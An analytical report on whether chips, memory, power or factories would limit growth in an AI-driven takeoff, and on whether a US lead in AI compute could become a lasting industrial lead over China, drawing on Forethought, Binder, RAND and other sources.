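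High memory prices also make spending a poor measure of compute. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of that increase paid for higher memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory takes 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take 68% in 2027, while their total spending grows by half. Their spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would then fall 9%. Such a cut is hard to reconcile with their plans to expand, so the 68% estimate may be too high.

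Prices are a weaker sign of shortage for leading-edge wafers. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple even when others would pay more. The shortage therefore shows up mainly in queues. For example, customers have booked 2-nanometer capacity through 2028. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, though these purchases include more than chips.

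### How the limit moved from power to chips

Advanced packaging limited AI chip production in 2023. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies most often ran short of power for their data centers. By early 2026, they were saying that chips were the bottleneck. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March, its chief operating officer said the bottleneck was memory.

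Such statements are weaker evidence than prices because the speakers have their own interests. A company that buys chips would like its suppliers to build more fabs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn four times the revenue if they had twice the compute. He was describing the effect of compute on output, but his company sells the chips. The statements are more convincing because buyers and suppliers agree and memory prices support them.

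The lag between investment and supply probably explains much of the change. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so projects begun during the power shortage of 2024 could open by 2026. Fabs take longer to build, and chipmakers had invested little in 2023 and 2024. CNAS adds that a company expecting to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. The power shortage may therefore have helped cause the chip shortage that followed.

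Power still limits some companies. Microsoft called energy its main concern in late 2025, months before OpenAI complained about chips. Which one limits a company depends on what it already owns and has ordered. A company with long-term chip contracts may be waiting for a substation, while another may have a powered building but no chips to put in it.

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft also cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. Late capacity could mean missing chips, power or buildings, so this is evidence of a shortage but doesn't show which input is short.

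Long waits for a grid connection or a transformer are ambiguous too. Developers often apply at several sites for one data center, so the queue overstates demand, and some avoid the wait by generating power on site. The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which suggests the largest builders are still finding electricity. A better test would compare idle chips with empty, powered halls. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 4 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025, though Epoch AI assumed an installation time of one quarter instead of measuring it.

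Money could run short before power does. Free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion for the four large spenders, and it was negative for three of them in the third quarter. But Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### How much AI could get out of existing factories

Broad industry could run short first because people need food, housing and weapons as well as computation. Once AI can plan and direct physical work, more computation adds little unless there are enough workers, machines and materials to carry out the plans. Forethought divides the growth that follows into three stages: AI-directed human labor, robot factories and manufacturing with very small machines.

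In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI system would watch the work and give advice in real time. It could also coordinate whole sites and redesign processes using the data it collected. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average |
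| Better-run organizations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move to physical jobs |
| Total | 12, rounded to about 10 | |

Each factor could be too high. Top firms often have better equipment, locations and suppliers as well as better management, and AI can copy only some of that. The best firms also tend to employ the best workers, so the first two factors partly overlap. But AI advice might raise workers above the best level seen today.

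A larger problem is that ten times the output needs roughly ten times the materials, and usually much more electricity and machine time. AI could reduce waste and run machines at night, but it couldn't build ten cars with the steel for one. The tenfold estimate is more useful as a limit on what better direction could achieve once supplies catch up than as a forecast for the first year.

### How fast robots could double

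In the second stage, robots replace human workers and build more robots, along with the factories that make them. Forethought's main estimate of the first doubling time asks how long today's factories would take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves:

doubling time = value of the physical capital ÷ value added per year

For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added. Both figures should be in trillions, since US GDP was about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing makes up roughly a tenth of it. The slip doesn't affect the ratio, which is about 2.1 years. (A summary table in the same note prints the formula upside down.)

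Forethought then adjusts this figure. Building factories quickly costs more, and the simple ratio ignores human labor, which is about half the cost of production. But automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought thinks this outweighs the labor cost. Better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, bringing it to roughly one year or less.

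The formula assumes that factories reinvest their output only at the end of the 2.1 years. If they reinvested continuously, they would double in about 1.4 years (2.1 × 0.69), before any help from AI. But some of the output must replace worn-out machines. If 10% of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years.

Forethought's second method estimates how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. A humanoid that works around the clock and is twice as productive per hour as an average worker does about $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. But that price holds only if the maker can spread the cost of its factory over many years, which it can't do if the number of robots must double within months. Allowing for new factories raises the estimate to one to two years, and cheap AI planning brings it back to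 about one. Forethought gives this method less weight, partly because it starts with perfect humanoids, which don't yet exist.

Growth would then speed up as makers learned to build robots more cheaply. Forethought expects one to five doublings before the growth rate doubles. If there were three doublings at each speed, and the first three took a year each, the stock of robots would grow eightfold in three years, eightfold again in the next year and a half, and eightfold again in the nine months after that. If the first three took two years each, all these times would double.

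The third stage relies on very small machines that can build larger objects, because small things can reproduce faster. Forethought argues that the number of machines could eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that living things can reproduce that fast, but not that anyone could engineer a factory that small. A three-year takeoff would probably end before this stage mattered.

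### Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy would double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used US input-output tables for 2017 that cover 402 industries. The calculation finds the fastest growth at which every industry still produces enough for all the others:

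output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

Suppose, for simplicity, that an economy has one industry, and each dollar of its yearly output uses up 40 cents of inputs and needs 80 cents of machines and buildings, 5% of which wear out each year. That leaves 56 cents for new capital, which is 70% of the existing 80 cents, so the industry can grow at 70% a year. If it reinvests continuously, it doubles in about one year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces and extra factories would have no workers.

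Binder's calculation improves on Forethought's because it includes the mines, power plants and suppliers that manufacturing relies on. The two results agree, but they aren't independent, because both divide production by capital using American data and Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest the method.

Getting to full automation takes longer. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in two more, and robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, as investors outbid consumers for machinery and construction workers.

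Binder also argues against giving chips a special role. The chips and robots that automation needs make up only a small part of total output, so even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow growth. If AI could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people it replaced could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

This argument is strong for a mature automated economy but weak for its first few years. Chips were also a tiny part of the cost of a car in 2021, when a chip shortage cut car production. The growth calculation assumes that chip production expands in step with everything else, while a fast takeoff begins with a fixed number of fabs. Displaced office workers can learn to assemble machines, but they can't replace a missing lithography machine. Binder's transition model uses only 71 sectors, and the standard US tables at that level combine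 chips with computers and other electronics, so the model would not show a shortage of HBM.

### How much compute it takes to direct the world's workers

Forethought and Binder both assume that AI labor is cheap and plentiful once AI can do the work. Dividing the installed stock by the compute needed to direct each worker tests that assumption:

workers directed at once = installed H100e × workers per agent ÷ H100e per agent

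OpenAI's spending on agents for its own research implied that one working agent occupies roughly 5 to 55 H100e. The world has about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. About half of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers are in farming or industry, which gives some 1.7 billion mainly manual workers. If each works 40 hours of the 168 in a week, about 400 million are at work at any one time.

| How AI directs the work | H100e per worker on shift | Workers the world's chips could direct at once | Share of the 400 million |
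|---|---|---|---|
| One agent each, high estimate | 55 | 0.9 million | 0.2% |
| One agent each, low estimate | 5 | 10 million | 2.5% |
| One agent for 20 workers, low estimate | 0.25 | 200 million | 50% |
| 100 tokens of advice a minute, at 200 tokens a second per H100e | 0.008 | 6 billion | 1,500% |

All four cases assume that the chips do nothing else. The break-even point is one H100e for every eight workers on shift. Whether chips or workers run short first depends on how much AI computation each worker needs. Chips run short long before workers do if each worker needs a dedicated agent of the kind that does research, but they are plentiful if a smaller model can send each worker a short instruction once a minute.

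Constant video monitoring, as Forethought imagines it, would probably fall between these cases. A system that follows a whole shift must process a long record, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that shortages will be worst for such long-context work. The same article predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best ones, which would reduce the compute needed to monitor each worker.

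Prices would also push companies toward lighter supervision. American laborers earn $13–26 an hour. Doubling the output of someone who earns $20 is worth about $20 an hour, enough to rent seven H100s at October's transaction price. A dedicated agent would barely cover its cost at the low estimate and would lose money at the high one. In countries with lower wages, it would rarely cover its cost. Developers competing to improve their models could also outbid factories for the same chips.

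If the world's capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as it did in the year Li measured, chips could run a dedicated agent for every manual worker on shift after about two and a half years at the low estimate and four at the high one. Reserving nine tenths of the compute for other work would add a year and a half. But if AI research doubled software efficiency every month, this would take five to nine months with no new chips, or eight to 12 months using only a tenth of existing chips. A rapid software takeoff would soon make factories the scarcer input, unless the work needs ever larger models.

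Whether chips or industry runs short first also depends on the country. The United States has 36 million H100e and about 13 million manufacturing workers, 3 million of them on shift at a time, which is about 12 H100e per worker on shift. China has 5 million H100e and at least 100 million manufacturing workers, about 24 million of them on shift, which is 0.2 H100e per worker on shift. At five H100e per agent, the United States could give every factory worker on shift an agent and still have more than half its chips left, while China could do so for only about 4% of its workers on shift. For factory work at that level of supervision, the United States would run short of factories first, and China would run short of chips first.

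A robot needs more compute than a person does, because it can work around the clock and needs instructions for every movement. Thirty million robots at 5 H100e each would take 150 million H100e, three times today's stock. But most movements need fast reflexes rather than deep reasoning, and a small processor inside the robot can handle many of them, though fabs would still have to make those processors.

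### How chips and industry depend on each other

A chip shortage affects industry almost at once. CNAS reports that analysts expect the memory shortage to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Robots need memory too, so a boom in AI data centers could limit production of the robots those data centers are meant to direct.

Fabs also need industry, but a shortage takes longer to affect them. An operating fab mainly needs chemicals, spare parts and a steady supply of power. New fabs take years to build, so faster construction and tool production would raise chip output only after a delay. Most factories can't help directly, since a car plant, for example, can't make the mirrors for a lithography machine. Over a decade, though, a country with more engineers, toolmakers and construction crews could train some of them to supply fabs.

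The need for electricity connects chips to broad industry sooner. If chip output followed the path projected for 2027 and 2028 and then grew 1.7-fold in 2029, the world would have about 510 million H100e at the end of that year. With a 72% share, the United States would have about 370 million. If these chips used 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, as OpenAI's data centers did in 2025, they would draw about 400 gigawatts, four fifths of what American power plants now produce on average. If newer chips halved the power needed per H100e, the total would still be two fifths of that production.

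In Binder's transition model, electricity generation doubles in four years, which could just about support that growth, but the doubling requires an all-out investment boom. With ordinary construction, power would probably become the tighter limit again within three years.

### The order in which limits are likely to bind

| Length of takeoff | Input likely to run short first | Evidence that would point elsewhere |
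|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | Chips already running | Many delivered chips sit unused for more than a quarter |
| 6 months to 2 years | HBM, leading-edge wafers and packaging | Memory prices fall while chip rents keep rising |
| 2 to 4 years | Electricity and data centers, with chips close behind | New sites open on time but stand partly empty |
| More than 4 years | Machine tools, construction and robots | Finished factories wait for chips or for AI to direct them |

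This order applies to the whole world and assumes that Taiwan keeps shipping chips. The boundaries are rough, and a software explosion could make factories the main limit within the first year. A collapse in funding would lower chip rents and memory prices without any increase in capacity, so lower prices are a sign of abundance only if supply has grown.

If factories were becoming the main limit, chip rents would fall while waiting times for machine tools grew and wages for electricians and construction workers rose sharply. Early factory trials would help most, because measuring how many H100e-hours a plant used per worker and how much its output rose would replace the least certain number in the calculation.

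## Check whether a chip lead becomes an industrial lead

AI workers can design a robot factory, but people and machines still have to build it. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, while most factories and manual workers are in other countries. The leader in chips becomes the leader in industry only if it can put enough factories to work, at home or abroad, before its rival's AI can do the same.

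### How a lead could widen by itself

If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them never changes. Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether advanced AI would end that pattern. Once a country can turn output into more labor, by building chips and robots, growth itself may speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

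*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With *k* at 0.1, two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1 move apart quickly:

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
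| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 to 1 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 to 1 |

After five years the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth.

The lead widens only if a country's growth accelerates as its own economy gets larger. With fixed technology, an automated economy grows at a constant rate. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But once the rival starts to grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at four.

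### What the leader would need

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone got advanced AI at once, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

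An AI lead might take the United States past that point. Davidson notes that Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (To get 70%, the eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) But GDP overstates American industrial strength, since it includes many services that don't help to build machines. In 2024 China had 2,027,200 factory robots and the United States had 393,700, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the think tank CSIS.

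The leader would also have to accept losses from reduced trade. No country makes everything it needs, and without ASML the United States would have to rediscover how to build the best lithography machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut output to a third everywhere, which would leave a leader with 60% of the world economy still at 60%. But that share holds only if both sides lose equally. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only halved, the two sides would be level. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, or a deal in which the leader keeps trading on terms that protect its position.

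Davidson is least sure about the last condition, that the leader must stop others from copying its technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century partly by adopting what others had invented. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, a graph of how its performance rose with computation made such systems much easier to reproduce. Robots and chips may be harder to protect than software because a buyer can take them apart. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell their inventions abroad, so its government would have to block many profitable sales.

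Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop this copying. Such an effort might follow a coup by a small group that wanted dominance. Davidson thinks the most likely route is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The US and its allies already produce more than half of world output, have a security motive, and would not have to shut out fellow democracies. Chip controls would also keep limiting a rival's AI labor after it had copied the software.

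The bloc would still have to hold together. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent this. But allies might want guarantees before they give up trade with China.

### Why most of the new factories could be abroad

Davidson expects most manufacturing after advanced AI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a large lead in AI. AI labor is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services to other countries. An American system might tell workers in a German factory how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, so production would stay there.

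Who profits is a separate matter. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but competition among several might leave most of the gains to the German manufacturer. American companies could also use their profits to buy factories abroad, but the host government could still tax or regulate those factories.

The US government could forbid such sales, but American AI companies might then lose customers to Chinese ones. That risk depends on China's chips as well as the quality of its models. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States and a much larger manufacturing workforce for its AI to direct, so it could not soon replace American AI services across Europe, even with equally good software. A German company with its own chips would be less exposed to a ban, because it could run an open-weight Chinese model on them.

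### Could a six-month lead be enough?

A critic replied to Davidson online that copying would be too slow to matter. If the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal pace, it makes 50 years of normal progress in six months. Engineers elsewhere, taking products apart at human speed, would learn to make things that were already obsolete. Spies would also learn less once AI systems had replaced the people who knew the secrets. On this view, even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

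The critic first gave this country a six-month lead and 5% of the world's compute, with the United States holding more than ten times as much. The critic immediately withdrew that version because the United States would use its chips to catch up quickly. The revised example simply assumes that the United States needs another six months to reach superintelligence. It shows what a lasting lead might achieve, but the critic also concedes that a large disadvantage in chips could keep the lead from lasting.

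Davidson objected that other countries would have AI too, and that copying a finished product should be easier than inventing it. The critic answered that those countries' AI would be far worse. Davidson then accepted that in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Copying with the weaker AI could well be too slow.

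Davidson and the critic still disagree about how the software and industrial explosions overlap. Davidson thinks software progress may level off while industry still has years of growth ahead, which would give followers time to obtain equally good AI. The critic expects the two explosions to happen at the same time, so that the leader already has most of the useful factories by the time others catch up.

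The doubling time of industry shows how much this matters. If a country grows while the rest of the world stands still, then:

growth needed to reach half = (1 − starting share) ÷ starting share

A country with 5% of world industry must grow 19-fold, and one with 25% must grow threefold.

| Doubling time of the leader's industry | Share after six months, starting from 5% | Share after six months, starting from 25% |
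|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7% | 32% |
| 3 months | 17% | 57% |
| 6 weeks | 51% | 87% |
| 1 month | 77% | 96% |

The one-year doubling that Forethought and Binder estimate is far too slow for either country. The small country needs a doubling every six weeks, starting on the first day. Davidson doubts that anyone can know whether doubling times under three months would follow so soon after a software explosion. The critic puts the chance that superintelligent systems could design and build nanoscale machines in under three months at between 5% and 50%.

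Existing companies are another obstacle. Davidson suggests that ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the follower instead. The critic thinks the leader could buy ASML, hack it or outbid it for its suppliers. Even if ASML cooperated, it would need months to assemble a lithography machine, so a leader six months ahead would have to rely on existing chips and fabs, or on technology that bypassed them.

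The same arithmetic applies to companies. Davidson imagines an AI company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson thought this unlikely, but later called it more plausible if the growth starts after a software explosion.

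### When an early lead lasts

A slower contest gives the follower more time to respond, but also the leader more time to reinvest. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models such a contest between two blocs over 20 years. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which the gap between the blocs widens by itself and the follower can't restore the balance.

The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI (*x*), in how widely its economy uses AI (*z*) and in hardware to run it (*h*). All are logarithms of ratios, so zero means that the blocs are equal. Without the temporary head start, the yearly changes are:

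change in *x* = *λₓx* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = *ρx* + *λ_z z* − *τ* × (any excess of *z* over *h*)

change in *h* = *μy* + *λₕh*

The income gap, *y*, grows with the gaps in technology and use, and investment in ordinary capital enlarges it.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *λₓ* | Below zero, copying closes the technology gap. Above zero, the gap feeds on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
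| *λ_z* | Speed at which the gap in use closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λₕ* | Speed at which the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *μ* | How strongly higher income raises hardware investment | 0.003 to 0.1 |

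Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values from these ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in 21% of them. In 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in the other 28% the gap was widening but had not reached that size by then. A longer head start mostly made the gap larger and had less effect on how often the blocs diverged.

The 51% is the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap, not a probability. It depends mainly on whether AI progress feeds on itself faster than rivals can copy it. The range for *λₓ* puts about five eighths of the runs above zero, where technology is self-reinforcing and the gap always widens by construction. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest, and they account for 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Sytsma set the top of the range for *λₓ* by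 assuming that a quarter of the leader's gain from automated AI research would survive copying.

Compute enters the model as a limit on how much AI a bloc can use, and as something a richer bloc can buy more of. When the technology gap doesn't feed on itself, this second effect produces nearly all of the hundredfold gaps. With fast investment and scarce hardware, the lead widens if:

*βμ* > *λₓ*(*λₕ* + *μ*)

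For example, if copying closes 10% of the technology gap a year, the hardware gap closes at 20% a year and *β* is 0.5, then *μ* must exceed about 0.033. On Sytsma's scale, that means spending roughly 3% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were already investing at an annual rate of between 2% and 3% of US GDP, far above the 0.3% at the bottom of the range.

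Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength package of restrictions on the leader's compute and hardware growth prevented 68% of the hundredfold gaps when technology was not self-reinforcing, but only 6% when it was. Because the follower imposes these restrictions on the leader, they resemble a Chinese cutoff of rare earths more than American controls on chips, and are poor evidence of how well the American controls would work.

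The model's main weakness in linking chips to industry is that it does not represent factories separately. It assumes that AI can fully replace human labor, combines all output into one product, and leaves out supply chains and explicit trade. Deployed AI therefore becomes output without needing a particular machine or a foreign plant. This makes the model more useful for judging whether a compute lead lasts than whether its owner can build things with it. The contest it describes is also slow, since even with self-reinforcing technology, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop.

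### Do authoritarian states build faster?

Forethought researchers think authoritarian countries might have a structural advantage. It could come from overriding objections to mines, power lines and factories more easily than democracies can. According to the policy journal American Affairs, the US government regulates software lightly, but legal constraints slow the construction of power plants, data centers and heavy industry. Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that China's policymakers care more about applying AI than about reaching human-level AI first.

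A modest difference in growth rates would add up over several years. If industry doubled every 12 months in one country and every 18 months in another, the first would grow eightfold in three years and the second fourfold. Over six months, the first would gain only about 12% relative to the second.

China's present advantages don't show that its political system causes faster building. China has five times as many factory robots as the United States and generates more than twice as much electricity, but those figures measure the size of its industry. Taiwan, a democracy, builds fabs much faster than the United States, so building quickly doesn't require authoritarian rule. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* says that Binder's estimate of annual doubling roughly holds under heavy regulation. If so, democracies could keep many of their rules and still grow quickly.

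Guo and Xu (2026) argue the opposite in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, saying that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation prevent China from leading. These are good reasons to doubt that China will put AI to profitable use in the next few years. The argument is weaker once an industrial explosion begins, because a government that wanted more robots could buy them itself, and idle factories would then be an asset.

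The safest assumption is that China starts with more industry and may build somewhat faster, because of advantages that a determined democracy could partly copy. Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter raises the possibility that an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. But industry in space would start from almost nothing, so it should not count in an estimate for a three-year takeoff.

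### What to check in a real case

The estimator should first check access to allied factories, because without them the United States starts far behind China in industry. The estimator should list the plants that make machine tools, robots, power equipment and chipmaking tools, and count an ally's plants only if its government would give the leader priority in a crisis. An ally that sells the same machines to both sides adds little to either side's lead. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an analysis of competition in each layer of AI technology, identifies gaps that countries can fill only as a coalition. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also treats the United States and its allies as one side, although Anthropic, as an AI developer, has a commercial interest in how governments define the race.

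The next thing to check is who can withhold AI services and how quickly. A provider that runs its model in American data centers can cut off a foreign factory within hours if its contracts or the law allow it. Cutting off the factory is much harder if the model and the chips are in the factory's own country. The US government has already shown that it will use such powers. Binder reports that it temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only days after its release. But a cutoff also stops the factory from producing for the leader, so the threat is most credible against factories that the leader doesn't need.

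The estimator also needs a date by which the rival will have comparable software. Caixin Global's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025) describes Chinese companies quickly replicating and deploying American breakthroughs. Theft could shorten the delay. In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called it "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American model. The United States could also copy China. CNAS (2026) advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal human-level AI if China develops it first.

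If only the leader's industry grows until the rival catches up, the industrial value of the delay is:

relative gain = 2^(length of lead ÷ doubling time)

If industry doubles every year, a four-month lead adds 26% to the leader's industry, and the United States would need about two years and four months to match China's present number of factory robots. If industry doubles every three months, the United States would need seven months. The lead lasts until the rival can run enough copies of the model to direct its factories. If the rival has few chips, that could be long after it obtains the model.
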